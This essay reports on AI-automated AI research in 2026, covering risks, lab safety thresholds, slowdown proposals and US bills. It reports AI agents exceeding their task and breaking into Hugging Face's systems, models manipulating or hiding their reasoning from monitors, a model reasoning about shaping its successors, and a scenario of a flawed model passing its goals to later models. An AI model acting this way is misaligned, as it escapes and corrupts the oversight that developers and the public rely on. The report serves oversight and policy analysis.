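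Such a trial would probably exaggerate AI's contribution at first, because people who have organised their work around agents need time to work well without them. It would also miss delayed effects, such as gains from a new idea that appear only in the next large training run. Running the trial would also be a big sacrifice for a company competing to release the best model, because it would have to take its best tool away from some of its researchers for two months.

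## What dangers does this add, and how are they handled?

METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled matters mostly because of what a larger speed-up could do. Many of the harms people fear from advanced AI, such as engineered viruses and attacks on computer networks, could happen even if AI never did any AI research. A system that can do its makers' work could bring those harms sooner, and it also adds dangers of its own. Ord describes several of these dangers briefly, and Chan and colleagues describe them at greater length. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's Jack Clark, and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton.

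### Capability gets ahead of safety work

Ord expects automated research to speed up the work that creates risk more than the work that reduces it. A company could make its models more capable much faster, while its managers would still need weeks to think through a decision and a legislature would still need months or years to pass a law.

Suppose a company releases a model every six months. If research becomes ten times faster and the schedule stays the same, each new model will contain five years of progress at the old rate. People would then have no experience with the models in between. Ord thinks society would lose the chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

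The imbalance is largest where defence depends on physical work. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly software, so AI could speed up both together.

There is little direct evidence that safety work is falling behind. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that in one week of July 2026, safety received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research. Safety's share of the computing power used for AI-driven research was about 12%, which suggests that safety researchers were using agents at least as heavily as their colleagues. But figures from a single week cannot show a trend, and Anthropic notes that some safety research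 depends more on people than on computers.

The main reply is that AI can also speed up safety research. Claude agents have already beaten two human researchers on a safety problem with a clear score. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that progress on *alignment*, which means getting an AI to try to do the right thing by human standards, has usually been closely tied to general progress in AI. For example, people could monitor models' written reasoning only once models began to reason in writing. But he warns that alignment may not improve fast enough to stay ahead of intelligence. Some of the most important safety questions, such as how a model will behave when it believes nobody is watching, have no clear score, and AI has so far been weakest at that kind of research.

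Chan and colleagues mention two other reasons why society might have more time. AI could become superhuman in narrow fields, such as mathematics and computer security, long before it becomes superhuman in general. This would help less if AI research were one of those early fields. Physical work may also stay slow, which would delay new vaccines as well as new weapons.

### People lose the chance and the skill to check

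As AI systems take over research, people see less of it and get less practice at it. By Anthropic's figures, about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. One automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and another reviews the records afterwards. According to Business Today, the first monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or over 21,000. The second passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

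People therefore looked closely at a few hundred cases a month and relied on software for the rest. That is a sensible use of their time if the monitors catch the serious cases. But the figures include only what the monitors caught, so we cannot tell from them how much the monitors missed.

One of the best tools for such monitoring is also getting weaker. Before a modern model answers, it writes out its reasoning, or *chain of thought*. OpenAI tries to train its models on their results without rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself, so that they have no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki gives three reasons why the company can rely on this less and less:

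- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning down.

He thinks researchers may be able to fix some of this, for instance with monitors that also read the activity inside the network. Until they do, he expects doubts about monitoring to hold back AI progress more and more.

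In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents went beyond their assigned task and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Chan and colleagues worry that more capable agents could keep running outside their makers' computers, in networks that people would struggle to shut down. They write that, at the extreme, such a loss of control could lead to human extinction.

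A company could use AI systems to watch other AI systems, though Chan and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. A predictor without goals, such as Bengio's Scientist AI, might be easier to trust with the job if it were capable enough. The company could also deliberately keep people involved in the research and accept slower progress, but it could then fall behind its competitors.

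### Flaws pass from one system to the next

A fault in an ordinary product stays in that product until its makers copy it into another. An AI system that helps to build its successor could pass on a fault by itself:

1. A model picks up an unwanted goal during training, and nobody notices.
2. The company uses the model to write training data, grade answers and run safety tests for the next one.
3. The model does this work in a way that favours its goal, or passes on its own blind spots without meaning to.
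4. The next model has the same fault, passes the tests, and goes to work on its own successor.

Ord warns that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later one in this way. Sarma and colleagues note that research agents already have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so an outside attacker who took control of one could also subtly influence later systems.

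Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, has found some evidence that a model might try this. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, unprompted, about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warns that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

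The finding makes the third step more plausible, because a real model has produced the kind of reasoning that step requires. It does not show that a model has passed a goal on to a successor. Good intentions are only partly reassuring, since developers sometimes give a model the wrong goal and need to be able to change it.

Companies can also check each new model before relying on it. If five generations of checks each had an independent 90% chance of catching a flaw, only one flaw in 100,000 would survive them all. But if every check missed the same flaws, one in ten would survive. Outside evaluators and separately trained monitors make the checks more independent.

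### A small lead becomes a large one

Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink and outact the rest. An intelligence explosion might end that balance, because a lead of a few months would give a far larger advantage than it does today.

Chan and colleagues describe how a state might use such a lead to turn a modest military advantage into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. Rivals who saw this coming might threaten or attack before anyone had that advantage. Within a country, people with secret access to the best systems could use them to influence important officials. A government that automated its main functions would also need fewer people to cooperate with it, and officials who refuse to carry out an order have often been a check on power.

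The usual reply is that capability spreads, and so far the leading models have not pulled far ahead of those anyone can download. Chan and colleagues accept that this spread could help preserve checks on power, and that advances in fields that favour defence could even make the world more stable.

But this reply conflicts with efforts to prevent misuse. If rivals can copy a model within months, no company dominates, but people who want to do harm can get the model too. Guarding models well means fewer criminals can use them, but it also gives the company's own leaders more power. A policy that deals with only one of these dangers could easily make the other worse.

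### What 25 researchers thought

Many AI researchers share these worries, though the best evidence comes from a small group. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report the interviews in which many researchers said AI lacked creativity. They invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. They found seven of the 25 through literature searches, eight through workshops at two large AI conferences, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations.

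Twenty of the 25 people interviewed named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 interviews, was that it would make every other AI risk worse. In 17 interviews, people worried that AI would develop faster than society could understand or control it, and in six they raised the concentration of power.

The 80% figure describes the people interviewed and can't be generalised to all AI researchers, because the sample was not random. People who had already thought about the subject were probably more likely to accept an interview, and some of the contacts came from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Field and colleagues did look for people who disagreed, and they describe the study as a way to learn people's reasons rather than to measure a consensus. The interviews also took place before most of the 2026 evidence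 about AI's role in research appeared.

The sharpest split was between researchers at the leading companies, who mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, and academics, who more often expected major obstacles. People at the companies said they had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. Academics said that many past promises about AI had failed, and that a researcher who talked about intelligence explosions could look like a crank. Each group also has an incentive to hold its view, since companies have to impress investors and academics have to satisfy sceptical reviewers.

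The researchers also disagreed about *red lines*, limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments when a system crosses them. One objection was that the more precisely a limit is defined, the less closely it matches the danger people care about. Another was that a limit blocks useful work if it is set too early and has no effect if it is set too late. Almost all the researchers favoured more transparency, and they had a practical reason to, since 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the best research systems for internal use.

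### Where companies draw the line

The leading companies' safety policies already include limits of this kind, and they treat AI research separately from misuse. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the thresholds for weapons depend on how much a model could help someone build a weapon, and the main protections are filters, controls on who can use the model, and security against theft. The threshold for AI research depends on how far AI could replace the company's researchers or speed up progress, even if every user means well. Reaching it therefore calls for protection against the company's own staff and the models themselves.

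The table compares that policy, in its July 2026 version, with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (2025).

| Company | Threshold based on what AI can do | Threshold based on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at up to five times the cost | Progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further |
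| OpenAI | "High": it helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. "Critical": it is a superhuman research scientist | "Critical": a new generation of models takes a fifth as long as in 2024, for several months |
| Google DeepMind | It could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | AI has made progress substantially faster than in the past |

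OpenAI's Critical level requires a fivefold speed-up, so a company could be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far below OpenAI's. OpenAI has placed GPT-6.2 Astra at High. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up, which would put it below its own threshold for pace.

Anthropic's doubling is a stricter test than it may sound. Progress has to be twice as fast as both the pace the company would expect without much help from AI and its best sustained pace without such help. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. If a normal year makes training nine times as effective, counting both computing power and better algorithms, a doubled year makes it 81 times as effective (9 × 9).

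Anthropic said in a stock market filing, which Rodriguez describes, that it has crossed the threshold for pace. Ajeya Cotra had already concluded this from METR's study, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic responded to the study by promising a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat. As for the other threshold, Anthropic wrote in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model was still well below the company's own researchers and engineers.

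Anthropic does not have to stop if it crosses the threshold. Its policy commits it to measures such as ambitious security projects, central records of all critical development work, regular tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that outsiders review. The policy also recommends a higher standard for the whole industry, under which a developer would have to make a strong case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whether through the models' own actions, thieves backed by a powerful state, or malicious insiders. The controls on insiders would cover everyone up to the chief executive.

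Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet the higher standard alone, because if it paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a real problem, but without that promise the threshold does little to restrain Anthropic while its rivals keep going. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz predicts that if a model crosses a threshold and seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find a way to ignore it.

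### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune, they wanted the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. In the text, which Clark prints, they explain that competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone.

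On September 6, the day OpenAI announced its automated research intern, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. He also wanted governments to require such standards, with auditors, public agencies or international bodies enforcing them.

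Pachocki thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this circular, since the answer to powerful AI is then more powerful AI. Pachocki's position is not quite contradictory, because people could use existing models to secure important computer systems while training of the next ones slows down. But he also writes that OpenAI is pursuing recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, which is the competitive pressure the July statement describes.

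On September 12, Amodei published a plan with three parts, which Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) summarises:

- Every leading company would give outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have. Anthropic said it would do this on its own, and would provide desks, badges and laptops.
- The US government could exempt AI companies from competition law so that they could agree on safety standards.
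- Democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, so that companies in China and elsewhere did not speed up while American ones slowed down.

Amodei thought that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within six to 12 months, or by September 2027 at the latest, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei wants AI companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let evaluators confirm it, though he says "pacing does not mean halting" (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*). Sam Altman promised to give evaluators the same access, Elon Musk agreed with Amodei, and Demis Hassabis said the direction was right but the details needed work.

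Others wanted much more. Days earlier, Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, had resigned from Anthropic. AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) quotes him saying the two companies were "gambling with our lives". In July, the nonprofit AI Futures Project had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The plan would slow research, make companies disclose more, and spread power among more companies and countries.

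President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed the September call, The Indian Express reports. Trump complained that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. In November, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported. Later that month, he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation, according to Bloomberg.

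There are also practical doubts about a slowdown. The Business Times questions whether competition authorities would allow rivals to coordinate, and how investors would react. Critics have dismissed some earlier warnings from AI executives as marketing. That suspicion is reasonable when a company gives up nothing to back its warning, but less so when it gives outsiders a desk and access to unreleased models. METR's data on Anthropic, which run until late October, show no sign of a slowdown.

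### Reporting rules and bills in Congress

Governments would find it hard to slow a process they cannot see. Chan and colleagues write that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must measure. They want policymakers to consider requiring standard reports to governments and outside auditors on the share of research that AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, how companies decide to give research agents a larger role, and incidents involving unreleased systems.

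They also suggest that outside experts could test systems before a company uses them internally, or work permanently inside the company. US regulators already supervise nuclear plants and large banks in similar ways. A government could go further and limit how much capabilities may increase in a given period. Chan and colleagues warn that if this power is badly designed, a government could use it to slow down every company except the one it favours.

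Anthropic has proposed a law that would require regular risk reports and independent evaluation. These would add to existing state laws: Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* notes that California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and information about their models' risks. According to The Decoder, the proposal would require a risk report at least every six months and notice of serious security incidents within 15 days, and would give the government power to block risky models. Anthropic also suggests a system for rating and assigning evaluators, so that a company could not choose the most lenient one.

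The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed measures specifically for automated AI research. They include making society more resilient to AI, preparing for international cooperation, and extending the US lead to give the country more time to manage the risks. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, welcomes the measures and compares today's AI industry to a car with an accelerator but no brake. Extending the lead is the most debatable of these measures, because a rival that sees the lead growing has more reason to hurry.

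By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, and none was law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes how they differ:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised *FRONTIER Act* sets no binding federal safety standards.
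- Senator Adam Schiff's *MONITOR Act* would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The *SAFE AI Act*, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The SAFE AI Act is best suited to addressing the dangers of automated research. A company can use a model to build its successor without ever releasing the model, so a rule that applies only at release could come too late. Evaluators inside the company could see that work as it happened.

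However, most of the draft's measures would not start until 18 months after the law passed. Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times faster within about 17 months of full automation if nothing else held it back. If Congress waited for full automation before passing the law, then by that calculation most of the measures would start after progress had already become ten times faster.
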